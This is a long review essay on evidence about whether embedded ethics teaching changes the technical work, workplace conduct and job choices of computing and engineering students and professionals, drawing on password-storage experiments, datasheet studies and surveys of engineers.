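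In one scenario, a programmer named Jim builds a website with a quiz that recommends the client's drug whatever the user answers, and nothing on the site marks it as an advertisement. He later learns that a woman who took the drug has killed herself, possibly because of its side effects. Twelve of the 33 computing students (36%) thought Jim had done nothing wrong, compared with 30 of the 40 others (75%). Most of those who excused him argued that he did his job, was just a coder, or did what he was asked. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, in which people separate their conduct from their moral standards, here by shifting responsibility to whoever gave the order.

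Some of the computing students who blamed Jim compared him to scientists who worked for the Nazis, whose story they had heard in a lecture. This is a modest form of transfer, because they applied a case from the course to a very different situation. But they were still taking the course, and a third of the class excused Jim. The difference between the two classes can't be attributed to the computing ethics course either, because the students had chosen their own fields, nobody recorded their views beforehand, and the other class was also studying ethics.

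In another scenario, a manager wants to deliver an app before the team has tested it properly. Fourteen of the 33 computing students would refuse to sign off, compared with 4 of the 40 students in the other class, and another 8 computing students would sign only if the app was not critical to safety. However, none of the computing students proposed raising their concerns and trying to convince the managers, the most popular answer in the other class (15 students). Hedayati Mehdiabadi concludes that the computing students found it harder to imagine having any influence beyond their assigned tasks. That could matter a lot at work, because an engineer who thinks the only options are to sign or refuse may well sign.

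*The Ethical Judgement Processes of Students in Computing* (Hedayati Mehdiabadi, 2018) is an earlier analysis, apparently of the same 33 students, that included interviews with 19 of them. It found that the students' decisions depended heavily on the details of the situation, especially whether they considered an issue relevant and their own responsibility. The researcher judged their decisions better when they thought about the end users in a caring way. This gives some support to the stakeholder exercises in many modules.

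### Password storage

People reading a vignette can more or less tell that it contains a dilemma. Experiments on password storage at the University of Bonn came closer to ordinary work, because half the participants got no hint of what the researchers were looking for. Courses usually treat password storage as security rather than ethics, but it raises a similar problem. The developer has to protect people who will never see the code, and the program appears to work just as well if she doesn't.

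A careful developer never stores the passwords themselves. The program adds random characters (a "salt") to each password and then hashes it, converting it into a string that nobody can practically convert back. Someone who steals the database then can't simply read the passwords.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues paid 20 computer science students €100 each to write the registration code for a social network in a session of up to eight hours. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about the usability of programming frameworks. None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords, although six of them had written code to store passwords before. Seven of the ten with the instruction added some protection, and four of those seven met the industry's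 best practice.

Knowledge made little difference without the instruction. One student who rated their knowledge of secure password storage 7 out of 7, but had no instruction to use it, left the passwords unprotected. Another who rated their knowledge 2 out of 7, but had the instruction, met best practice. In a pilot, some students who had finished the task without protecting the passwords already had the skill to do so, and they went back and fixed their code after reading the researchers' survey questions about security.

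When the researchers expanded the study to 40 students, 12 of the 20 instructed to store passwords securely produced a solution with some security, compared with none of the 20 without the instruction. Many of those who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers, who learned only afterwards that the job was a study. The researchers excluded one freelancer who had suspected this from the comparison. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers with the instruction stored the passwords securely, compared with 4 of the 21 without it. These results were slightly better than those in the laboratory, but most freelancers still did not protect the passwords unless the client asked.

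The freelancers' own descriptions of their habits were unreliable. Thirty said afterwards that they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of these had just submitted insecure code. Naiakshina and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. The same bias could affect any survey in which engineers report what they would do at work.

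Being told to protect the passwords made developers try, but how well they did it depended on what they knew. The standard for "secure" was low enough to include outdated methods, and only 5 of the 21 freelancers with the instruction met best practice at the first attempt. Eight freelancers, including some who had been slow to add any protection, ended up using Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One of them thought it would be very hard to crack. The researchers also asked 18 freelancers to fix insecure first submissions. One called the job "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, using an outdated method.

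### Documentation for a dataset

Participants in the password experiments were told what the problem was and asked to solve it. Machine learning engineers more often have to work out for themselves what is wrong with a dataset. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps them do so. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

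Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers, eight of them students, the same task. A national chain of jewelry stores wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and eventually to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. The training photos mostly showed white people and men, and the people in them may not have agreed to their use. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they explored the materials and made a plan, and Boyd did not mention ethics until the interview afterwards.

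Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue while working, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the comparison is only suggestive. The datasheet also pointed engineers to some of the ethical issues by telling them that the photos came from a mostly white and male source and that the subjects might not have consented. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when bias in policing was already on people's minds.

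In the recordings, four engineers first mentioned an ethical issue while reading the datasheet. One of them began to wonder about skin tones while reading how the images had been selected, a purely technical point. Another engineer joked through most of the datasheet that it was irrelevant to the task, then read that no one had analyzed the dataset's impact on the people in it and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

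Asking directly worked even better. When Boyd asked in the interview whether the task raised any ethical or legal issues, all but one of the engineers who had not yet mentioned an issue could name one. Almost all the engineers knew enough to recognize a problem, but about half had not looked for one until asked, or had not thought it worth mentioning.

Engineers who noticed the problem disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the photos to match the population of the United States, others wanted them to match the stores' customers, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening photos of light-skinned people, though one soon rejected the idea. Many engineers worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it. These problems require judgment, and practice in a module might help with them more than a document could.

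### Reminders and technical guidance

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) and evaluated the finished algorithms. About 400 machine learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's math skills from details on a job application. Roughly four-fifths were in a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The people in the data had taken a math test, so the researchers could check every algorithm's predictions against the real scores.

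The engineers worked under one of four conditions, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None |
| Representative | None |
| Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting the data |

Representative data reduced bias the most. The reminder about bias made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most engineers who received it did not follow it, and the resulting algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

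Of the existing experiments, this one comes closest to testing how ethics teaching affects real technical work. It shows that telling engineers to think about bias is not enough if they don't know how to correct it. Giving them a method in the middle of a graded assignment is also a poor way to teach it. A module that had students practice the correction beforehand might have worked better, although the experiment didn't test that. The engineers who understood the guide may also have been the most capable, in which case some of their success had little to do with the guide.

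### Prompts during work and earlier teaching

In the password studies, a sentence in the task description had more effect than students' existing knowledge. This fits the idea behind Harvard's program that technical work leaves little attention for ethics. But it casts doubt on modules as the solution, because students take them months or years before the task, whereas they read the sentence as part of the task.

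Besides serving as a reminder, a client's request for secure storage shows the developer that it is part of the job and that the client is willing to pay for it. Many freelancers said that security belonged in the client's requirements, and one asked for another €20 to add it. One of the Bonn students knew that passwords should be stored securely but pointed out that the task "didn't mention anything about that". This student had noticed the issue but did not treat it as a responsibility. Universities can teach engineers to notice such issues but can't authorize them to spend an employer's time on the work.

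Prompts also have weaknesses. Boyd warns that engineers who meet the same ethics question in every meeting or form may eventually answer "no" out of habit. A cue that seems obvious to its designers can also fail completely. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports that 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions taken from datasheets without connecting them with responsible AI. The datasheet may have prompted these practitioners less because they were filling it in, whereas Boyd's engineers were reading a completed one.

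Earlier knowledge can also lead engineers to raise ethical issues. One of Boyd's engineers had no datasheet but raised the issue of bias within 90 seconds, citing Joy Buolamwini's "Coded Bias" project on facial recognition. Teachers hope ethics modules will have this effect. Although this is a single case, it suggests that engineers may remember a vivid example from the same kind of technology when they would not think of a general principle.

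Someone has to notice a problem before prompting others to address it, as when a manager adds "store the passwords securely" to a specification or an engineer documents who is missing from a dataset. Ethics teaching could therefore influence a whole team through the few people who set its tasks, even if most graduates never act on it unprompted. None of these experiments varied what participants had learned about ethics in earlier courses, so they can't show whether this happens or whether such teaching is useless.

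### Controlled tests of modules

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published randomized trial that measures how an embedded ethics module affects code, designs or graded technical decisions. The classroom evaluations at Toronto, Colorado and elsewhere lacked random assignment, a measure of technical work, or both. Cowgill and colleagues used random assignment and examined real algorithms, but they tested a reminder and a guide rather than an ethics module. Dougherty knows of no study that tests whether ethics teaching in theory courses, which cover the mathematical side of computing, carries over to later technical courses.

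The trial in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) shows that computing departments can run such experiments. Researchers randomly assigned students in a required introductory programming course to four versions of a lab on the ethical use of AI for learning. They tested the students immediately and again about six weeks later, in a supervised exam without AI. The brief instruction improved how students wrote prompts when using AI to learn. This is a skill rather than just an attitude, but it concerns the students' own studying, not how their software affects other people.

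Researchers could adapt the password experiments to test a real module. They could randomly assign half the sections of a large course to take a privacy module early in the term and the other half to take it at the end. In between, every student would build the same registration page from a specification that left out how to store passwords and how much personal data to collect. Graders who didn't know each student's section could then check who had protected the users. The main difficulty would be students comparing notes across sections, which Cowgill and colleagues also had to guard against in their bootcamp.

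## Follow-ups on work placements and in engineering jobs

No published experiment has tracked a module's effect into technical work. The closest evidence comes from studies of what people noticed and did on work placements or in engineering jobs, and nearly all of these studies rely on what participants remember and choose to report.

### Toronto students on placements

After finding that modules raised students' interest and confidence, the University of Toronto team studied students who had gone on to a work experience in industry or research. *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether modules led these students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether the students were better at recognizing ethical issues at work, and whether they thought the modules had helped them handle those issues. According to the abstract,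 the results suggest that modules "can indeed have this kind of positive impact", but the question needs further assessment.

Diane Horton made a stronger claim than the abstract in *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations into tech*, a University of Toronto article about an award to the team. She said they had evidence that students were better able to identify ethical issues in their work after modules in only one or two courses. The abstract's wording is safer to rely on, because "can" is accurate even if only some students benefited.

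The findings also differ in how strong they could be as evidence. Reading up on ethics unprompted is an action, though students might have done it without the module. Students who say a module helped them may be mistaken, since people are often wrong about where they picked up a habit. Being "better able" to recognize issues implies a comparison with other students, which is hard to make fairly because placements vary so much. A student who handles medical records for a summer will run into privacy problems that a student fixing an internal scheduling tool will not, whatever either learned in class.

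Placements are also unrepresentative of working life. Students on placement are junior, temporary and often hoping for a job offer, which may make them more timid than they will be later. But they took their modules recently, so they remember the material better than they will after five years of work.

### What the workplace teaches

Students on placement spend months learning informally how engineers treat ethical problems. *Encountering Engineering Ethics in the Workplace* (Kim, Howland and Jesiek, 2021) draws on a study that began with 757 engineering students at four American universities and ended with interviews of 33 of them in their fourth year. Twenty-six of the 33 mentioned an internship or similar job from which they seemed to have learned something about ethics. In an analysis apparently based on the same interviews, Howland and colleagues concluded that work experience was especially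 significant for learning ethics in a professional context, more so than academic experience. If placement students become good at spotting ethical issues, the placement may therefore be part of the reason.

Students on placements sometimes learn lessons that a university would not choose. Benson, a chemical engineering student, spent an internship reviewing about 15 years of risk evaluations at a large company. He was uncomfortable with how engineers at the sites dismissed risks that were expensive to fix, and he compared it to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, though he thought it less extreme. When he asked his supervisor how to balance risk and cost, the supervisor agreed that it was hard. Benson concluded that nobody follows the chemical engineers' code of ethics completely: "That's not real. That's an ideal." He came away more cynical, and nothing in his account suggests that the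 evaluations changed. A survey would still count him as someone who noticed an ethical issue and acted on it by raising it with a manager.

Phineas, a materials engineering student, worked for a year at an automotive supplier where colleagues decided which problems to hide from the customer. For example, they would say they were making a pedal stronger without mentioning that it had been failing. She thought from early on that the customer should know, as her manager did, but she kept quiet. By her third stint at the company she had earned her co-workers' respect, and she began telling the project manager to pass the information on. She had seen the ethical problem all along but needed standing in the team to speak up, and she could not have acquired that in a classroom.

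Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier interview study by Rulifson and Bielefeldt, in which 7 of 15 students linked an internship to learning about socially responsible engineering. Only 4 of those 7 said the internship had broadened their view of their responsibilities.

A permanent job does not seem to make engineers more concerned about ethics either. Erin Cech, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, followed 326 engineering students from four US colleges and published the results in 2014. She and the doctoral candidate Elana Goldenkoff write in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* (The Conversation, 2024) that the students became less concerned about their ethical responsibilities during their degrees, and that their concern did not recover after they started work. A module that only stopped this decline would do some good, but a survey of its students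 might show no change.

### A national survey of engineers

Cech and Cynthia Finelli, an engineering professor at Michigan, later surveyed a representative sample of more than 500 practicing American engineers about their training in public welfare responsibilities, the duty to consider the safety, health and wider interests of the people a technology affects. *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024) reports that engineers who had this training in their engineering classes were more likely than others to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on one that concerned them. They also better understood their duty to protect the public. Training elsewhere in college, at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference.

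The Conversation reports that engineers with the training were 30% more likely than those without it to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action. These are the most encouraging figures in the literature, and they concern people who may have left college decades ago. But both are relative differences, so the absolute gaps depend on how many engineers without the training noticed an issue or acted.

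The other published figures allow a rough estimate of how training relates to noticing ethical issues. Over a quarter of the engineers had encountered a concerning ethical situation at work. In the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), Cech says that only about a third of employed engineers had this kind of training in their undergraduate engineering programs. If these figures describe the same groups and the same kind of issue, about 32% of engineers with the training noticed an issue, compared with about 25% of those without it, a difference of about one engineer in 14.

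The 52% is harder to interpret because Goldenkoff and Cech do not specify whether it compares all engineers or only those who had noticed an issue. The table shows how much this matters for 200 engineers with training and 200 without, assuming for illustration that half of the untrained engineers who noticed an issue did something about it.

| Group | Noticed an issue | Acted | Share of noticers who acted |
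|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| With training, if the 52% compares all engineers | 65 | 38 | 58% |
| With training, if the 52% compares only those who noticed | 65 | 49 | 76% |

On the first reading, training is associated mainly with noticing problems. More trained engineers saw a problem, which accounts for more than half of the 13 extra people who acted, and those who saw one were only slightly more likely to act. On the second reading, trained engineers were much more likely to act, but that comparison would rest on about 55 trained engineers and 80 others, so chance could have affected it a lot. Regressions also often produce odds rather than shares. A 52% rise in the odds would raise a share of 50% only to 60%, which would make the second reading similar to the first.

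*Left on their Own* (Goldenkoff and Cech, 2024) reports that 46% of the engineers in a national survey had received ethics training at work, but that it did not significantly increase their awareness of their responsibilities to the public. Engineering classes mattered more than other parts of college, which fits the case for embedding ethics in technical courses. Cech thinks that students learn early on to regard technical classes as the ones that count, so discussing public welfare there shows them that it will matter in their jobs. She also thinks that companies have reasons not to offer training that would lead engineers to question the company's work. The survey covered engineers from many fields, not just computing, and anything from a single lecture to a whole course could count as training.

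### One dilemma for 120 engineers

A smaller survey avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same kind of situation. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli recruited 120 working engineers through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The engineers had finished their highest degree an average of about nine years earlier. Each read a vignette in which their boss at a phone company was falsifying data and nobody else knew. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer a version in which the data concerned toxic materials in a camera, the camera's failure to work equally well on dark and light skin, its accessibility to disabled people, or sexual harassment in the team.

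The engineers then rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. Those who remembered learning about ethical responsibilities as undergraduates agreed less that the issue was irrelevant to their work, by a full point on average. The difference was 0.9 points for training in public welfare and 0.8 points for training in the societal consequences of design. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for education, years since the degree, gender, race and country of birth.

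The results about reporting the boss were weaker. Engineers with training in public welfare were about half a point less likely to say that reporting was outside their comfort zone, or that colleagues might respect them less for it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The other kinds of training had smaller associations with both answers. Four of the study's 12 comparisons were significant, and three of those concerned relevance. This is what one would expect if teaching helped engineers see an ethical issue as their business but did not make it much easier to report.

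The fourth significant result is ambiguous. Engineers who had learned about societal consequences were less inclined to agree that this sort of thing "happens all the time" in organizations. Cech and Finelli interpret agreement as downplaying the incident, but it could also be an accurate report from someone who has seen a lot of falsified data. They themselves cite a 2020 interview study by T. L. Adams in which nearly three-quarters of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma.

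Responses to a vignette can't show what anyone did at work. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since the engineers were asked about their training before they read about the boss. Someone who has just said they studied the ethical responsibilities of engineers may find it awkward to call a falsified safety report irrelevant.

### Computing ethics courses and reported action

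For computing in particular, the best evidence comes from the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index, a questionnaire by Padiyath and colleagues. It rests on the theory that the people who act will be those who both see how technology can harm or exclude others and believe they can do something about it. The team checked this against what participants reported about their own computing jobs.

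Of the 278 people who had worked in the industry, 132 (about 47%) had encountered an ethical concern there. They valued ethics training slightly more than the others did (a standardized coefficient of 0.13) and gave slightly more weight to the views of marginalized groups (0.12). The researchers had expected people with a strong faith in technical fixes to notice fewer issues, but found no significant relationship (0.04). This is somewhat reassuring because people who had taken an ethics course held this faith more strongly, although it could still affect what they do about the problems they notice.

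People who had acted on a concern were also somewhat more confident, but the regressions predict confidence from reported conduct. They do not show how much more likely a confident person is to act, let alone what would happen if a course made that person more confident. The team also doesn't report whether people who had taken a course noticed or acted on concerns more often than others, although it appears to have asked the same people about their courses and about what they noticed and did.

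Judging by the published coefficients, such a comparison would probably have found little. Taking a course was associated with higher confidence (0.30), and confidence was associated with having acted (0.16). If courses affected action only through confidence, the link between course and action would be about 0.30 × 0.16, or 0.05. Detecting a link that weak would take roughly 3,000 respondents who had met an ethical problem, and this survey had 132. The link could be stronger if courses also work in other ways, which they might, for instance by teaching people how to make a case to a manager.

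The survey asked only about dedicated courses, which 62% of participants had completed. People who had taken only modules presumably answered no and were placed in the comparison group. If modules do any good, this would make the courses look less effective than they are. Padiyath and colleagues warn that embedded teaching might produce a different pattern.

### Other explanations

Differences in memory may explain much of the link between training and conduct. Engineers who have struggled with an ethical problem at work may be more likely to remember a lecture that touched on it than classmates who have not. The national survey asked engineers to recall both their training and what they had noticed, so this difference would create a link even if the training had no effect.

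A modest difference in memory would be enough to produce the gap in the national survey. Suppose that 200 out of 400 engineers heard a lecture on public welfare that had no effect on whether they noticed ethical issues, and that 50 people in each half later noticed one. Of those who heard the lecture, 80% of the people who noticed an issue remember the lecture, but only 60% of the rest do. In a survey, 31% of the engineers who report training would then say they had noticed an issue, compared with 22% of those who report none. That gap is larger than the one in the national survey.

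Some evidence suggests that engineers forget a lot of their ethics teaching. Accredited engineering programs in the United States have to cover professional and ethical responsibilities. Yet only about a third of the engineers in the national survey reported training in public welfare from their programs, and only 32% of the 120 in the earlier study remembered learning about ethical responsibilities as undergraduates. Many of the rest had probably received some teaching and forgotten it, though some will have attended unaccredited programs, and others may have sat through a lecture on a code of ethics that they didn't think worth counting.

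In 2022, Cech and Finelli used an invented dilemma partly because engineers' interpretations of past events could get mixed up with their memories of college. The national survey lacked this protection because it asked about real conduct. In that survey, workplace training had little association with the outcomes, which is some evidence against the memory explanation. If concerned engineers simply remembered all ethics training better, workplace training should have shown a similar link. But workplace training is usually more recent, so forgetting would distort engineers' reports of it less.

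Self-selection would explain the difference between classes and workplaces more easily. Students can often choose which courses to take, while employers often make ethics training compulsory, so it reaches employees who are indifferent to ethics as well as those who care about it. Cech and Finelli (2025), in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, describe a one-credit elective they taught to 16 engineering students. They suspect that those who enrolled were already more committed to public welfare than average, and point out that this could make their before-and-after results too low, since committed students have less room to change. In a survey that compares people with and without training, the same tendency makes the results too high, because a student who cared enough at 20 to choose such a course might well speak up at 35 without it. Regression can adjust for recorded differences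 such as age, but not for how much someone cared beforehand, unless a researcher asked at the time.

Engineers who care about ethics may also choose different jobs. Someone who works on medical devices or product safety will come across more ethical problems than someone in lower-risk work, and so will have more to report.

Trained engineers may also apply the word "ethical" to more of what they see. Beatrice, another student Kim and colleagues interviewed, was an intern at a structural design company. She said there were no ethical dilemmas there, but then described a problem she had been working on that day and called it a moral dilemma. Someone had already installed a beam of the wrong size, and she had wondered how far it could fall below the company's conservative safety standard before she had to reject it. If a survey had asked her whether she had met an ethical issue at work, she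 might well have answered "no".

Differences in what people count as an ethical problem may partly explain why the share of engineers who report one ranges from just over a quarter in the national survey to nearly half in Padiyath's and nearly three-quarters in Adams's. They also affect how to interpret the 30%. If a course leads engineers to see a question about a beam as an ethical one, it has done part of what its teachers intended, and the higher rate of noticing is a real effect. But some of the extra issues will be small ones that an engineer can settle by talking to a colleague, so the figure for action would rise too, even if no one had become more willing to refuse an order or confront a boss.

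### Knowing whom to tell

Interviews with people about to enter the profession suggest that recognizing possible harms is easier than responding to them. Goldenkoff and Cech spoke to 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering in 2022 and 2023. Nearly all had done internships, and a little under half had held full-time jobs. Most could name ways AI might do harm, such as biased training data or loss of privacy. But more than half felt ill-equipped to respond if they encountered something unethical at work, and many had never considered that they might.

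Even the more confident students tended to have a plan with only one step. One said he would go to his managers, whom he trusted, but when asked what he would do if they weren't receptive, he was not sure. Another asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Collins, 2026), which draws on more recent interviews with AI and software engineers, likewise found engineers who were aware of harms but lacked the power to act on that awareness.

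Cech and Finelli designed their elective with this weakness in mind. Two of its seven weeks covered ways to intervene. Students drafted an opinion article about a technology that worried them, learned about legal protections for whistleblowers, and planned how they would report several examples of wrongdoing. Few ethics modules have time for this, although engineers are arguably least likely to learn this part of the subject on the job. By the end, the students worried more about new technology's effects on people's privacy and security, and agreed more strongly that they wanted a career that helps people. Cech and Finelli gave their final survey on the last day of class, before any students could have used what they learned in a new job.

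## What computing students choose in the job search

Students can act on what they learned in an ethics module before they have a job, by choosing where to apply. For many, this is the first decision in which an ethical concern could cost them money, because the employers they object to may also pay the most. It also lets researchers compare a student's stated concerns with a list of real employers, instead of asking about a hypothetical boss.

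For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, 90 of whom were in their final year or had just finished. Nearly all attended institutions that required some ethics teaching. On average, they ranked ethics below every other listed job consideration, and most had applied to a large technology company. How badly this reflects on ethics teaching depends partly on what the researchers counted as a conflict between an ethical concern and a job application.

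### Matching concerns to employers

Students ranked what mattered to them in a job and ticked the large companies they had applied to. They then gave their views on five issues: military use of their work, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy, and harm to mental health. For each issue, they could choose "no concern", "slight concern", "concern" or "strong concern". A "slight concern" or a "concern" meant they would avoid certain teams but still apply to others at the same company. Only a "strong concern" meant they would not apply to the company at all.

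The survey software then compared students' concerns with the companies they had applied to. For example, a student who had applied to Amazon and had any concern about military use would read that Amazon provides cloud services to the US military. She would then say whether she had known this and whether it changed her opinion of applying there.

To get frank answers, the researchers told students that the survey was about job preferences and asked about employers before asking about ethics. Students therefore had little reason to hide where they had applied.

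But Abdalla and colleagues defined a conflict broadly. A student who had a slight concern about military work and applied only to Amazon's shopping business would have counted as having a conflict, even though she had done what she said she would do. They do not report how many conflicts involved a strong concern, the only level that applying to the company plainly contradicts.

### Priorities and applications

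Students ranked six considerations from 1 (most important) to 6. Pay had the highest average rank at 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47), workplace culture (4.09), and social and ethical concerns (5.01). Some students ranked ethics above last place, since its average would otherwise have been 6. The ranking also doesn't show whether a student would refuse to work for certain employers. Someone who would never work for an arms manufacturer, but who chooses among all other employers by salary, could truthfully rank pay first and ethics last.

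Of the 129 respondents, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, as had 70% of the final-year students and graduates. The table shows this subgroup's concerns. Its last column covers only those who had some concern about an issue and had applied to a company with a relevant record.

| Issue | No concern | Strong concern | Already knew some or all of the company's record |
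|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | 48% | 13% | 6 of 12 |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17% | 16% | 12 of 17 |
| Environmental damage | 21% | 9% | 6 of 14 |
| Invasion of privacy | 22% | 22% | 11 of 17 |
| Harm to mental health | 26% | 23% | 10 of 12 |

Abdalla and colleagues suggest that teaching may partly explain why students worried less about military use. They cite Fiesler, Garrett and Beard's 2020 analysis of technology ethics syllabi, in which just over half covered privacy and surveillance and none covered military applications. But students have more personal experience of losing their privacy than of war, so they might have answered the same way without any course.

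In 27 of the 72 answers in the last column, the student hadn't known about the company's record, and so hadn't ignored a concern when applying. Courses could easily help students find out. *How To Interview A Tech Company*, a guide from the research institute AI Now, gives students ten questions about ethics and equity to ask an employer before accepting a job.

In the other 45 answers, the student knew at least part of the record and had applied anyway. After reading the examples, 55% of the respondents with a conflict said they were less likely to apply to the company. Nobody checked whether they later withdrew an application or turned down an offer, and respondents could easily express doubts right after reading about a company's misdeeds without having to act on them.

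### How students explained their choices

Some job seekers excused themselves much as some of Hedayati Mehdiabadi's students had excused the programmer of the misleading drug quiz. Abdalla and colleagues sorted students' explanations of their views and found that the most common category was moral disengagement, which appeared in the answers of 18% of respondents. They draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura to explain that moral disengagement lets people feel less guilty and keep a good opinion of themselves.

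Some students minimized the harm. One who was relaxed about surveillance asked, "what's the worst they could do to me?" Others shifted responsibility to managers or legislators or, on mental health, to the people using the product ("People need more self control"). Students also commonly argued that someone else would take the job if they didn't, or that every large company ends up doing something objectionable.

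Other students saw the conflict but went ahead anyway. One would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless, and another said their decision to apply to a company depended on how much it would pay for their morals. Among those who said the information would not change their decision, about a fifth said salary and prestige outweighed their ethical concerns. About as many wanted to learn more about the company or their exact role.

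An ethics module can show students why "someone else would do it" is a weak excuse, which may make it harder for them to use. It can't do much for a student who already agrees that the job is wrong but needs the money. Canadian respondents in particular often said they were desperate for work. Abdalla and colleagues accept that ethics teaching will probably help most when students have real alternatives, and suggest more support for those seeking jobs in government, nonprofits or public interest technology.

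It is also hard to tell an excuse from a sincere moral view. A student who says that legislators should deal with privacy may be avoiding responsibility, or may believe that laws work better than individual refusals. Many students concerned about military use said it depended on what their own team did. That could be a rationalization, but an engineer who writes captioning software bears less responsibility for a company's military contracts than one who works on them.

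### Good reasons to apply

Some respondents supported military work on moral grounds. One wrote, "It would be an honor to serve my country through my work." Another expected such work to feel patriotic and fulfilling. Some also approved of spying on foreigners, though not on Americans. Abdalla and colleagues link these views to the place of the military in American life, including Hollywood films and flyovers at sporting events, which may explain where the views come from but doesn't show that they are wrong.

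Researchers who count every application to a military contractor as an ethical failure are partly measuring whether students agree with them about military work. Thoughtful people disagree about such work, and a student could finish an excellent ethics module more convinced that a democracy needs good engineers in its defense industry. Northeastern's module, for instance, taught students a method for analyzing values and did not tell them which employers to avoid.

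A student may also hope to improve a company from the inside. *Entering the Techlash* (Sarder and Fiesler, 2022) quotes the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who described a cycle in which scandals made it harder for the company to hire, which left projects understaffed and led to more scandals. If developers who care about ethics stay away, such companies become harder to fix. But only one of the 12 graduating students interviewed for the paper talked about making a company "slightly less evil" from within. Another had turned down a job at Tesla because of what she had read about its treatment of women and minorities, and because she thought an intern couldn't change anything. She was probably right about interns, since most employees have little power over such matters.

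Even with a perfect measure of ethical choice, Abdalla's survey could not show what the teaching achieved, because it included almost no students who had not been taught ethics. The respondents had also volunteered after seeing an email or a post on a university forum. Abdalla and colleagues point out that people who answer surveys without a reward tend to be more socially engaged, so computing students in general may care even less about an employer's ethics than the respondents did.

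Students' courses may not have prepared them to choose an employer on ethical grounds. The researchers read ethics syllabi from the six institutions with the most respondents, and only one explicitly described students as having moral responsibilities as future workers. A student can learn a lot about biased algorithms without ever discussing in class whether to work for a company that sells them.

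### What students think their peers believe

For each issue, students also chose the statement they thought best described most job-seeking computer science graduates. On privacy, 22% of the final-year students and graduates were strongly concerned themselves, but only 1% thought most graduates were. On mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how many of their peers share their concerns.

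These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the students were choosing among statements, not estimating a percentage. If 22% of graduates are strongly concerned about privacy, then most graduates aren't, and the 99% of students who chose another statement were right.

The "no concern" answers are more convincing evidence that students misjudged their peers. Only 26% of students had no concern about harming people's mental health, yet 43% thought that most graduates had none. For the environment, the figures were 21% and 37%. If the sample is typical, a large minority were wrong about their peers, since most students had at least a slight concern about each issue. The belief that most graduates had no concern was closer to the truth for military use, where nearly half of the students had none.

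Abdalla and colleagues offer two explanations. Students may keep quiet because they think employers or classmates will see their concerns as political. A student who helped with the study asked to remain anonymous for fear of harming their career. Students may also judge their peers' concerns by what they do, and so not notice that a classmate who applies to Meta is worried about privacy.

If students do misjudge their peers, a module might help in a way that a survey of individual attitudes would miss. An open discussion shows students that others in the room have similar doubts, which may make it easier for them to raise a concern later. The survey did not test whether classroom discussion corrects the mistake. An instructor could try to correct it by collecting anonymous answers to these questions and showing the class the results.

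### What recruiters reward

None of the 12 students in Sarder and Fiesler's study thought knowing about ethical issues would help them get a job. One thought companies mainly want to know, "Can you just do what you're told better?" Yet most believed this knowledge would make them better at the job. All 12 were finishing computing-related degrees at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2022, and the interviewers had not told them in advance that the study was about ethics.

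Almost all the students said they would overlook most ethical issues for a high enough salary, and some seemed surprised by their own answer. One admitted that taking $400,000 a year from Facebook would be hypocritical but planned to do it for only a couple of years. Most of the students who had taken ethics modules in technical classes described them as cursory. One recalled teachers mentioning ethics on the last day of class, which is not what the founders of Harvard's program intended.

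Sarder and Fiesler did not ask any recruiters whether the students' beliefs about employers were true, but these beliefs can affect what students do even if they are wrong. A student with a few free hours before an interview will practice coding problems if she thinks that only coding counts. Abdalla and colleagues argue that when the most desirable jobs, internships and lab placements reward only technical skill, students learn that they don't need to think critically about ethics. They cite several studies on how universities and hiring shape students' priorities, including Kirdani-Ryan, Ko and Borisova (2023), *Taught to be automata*.

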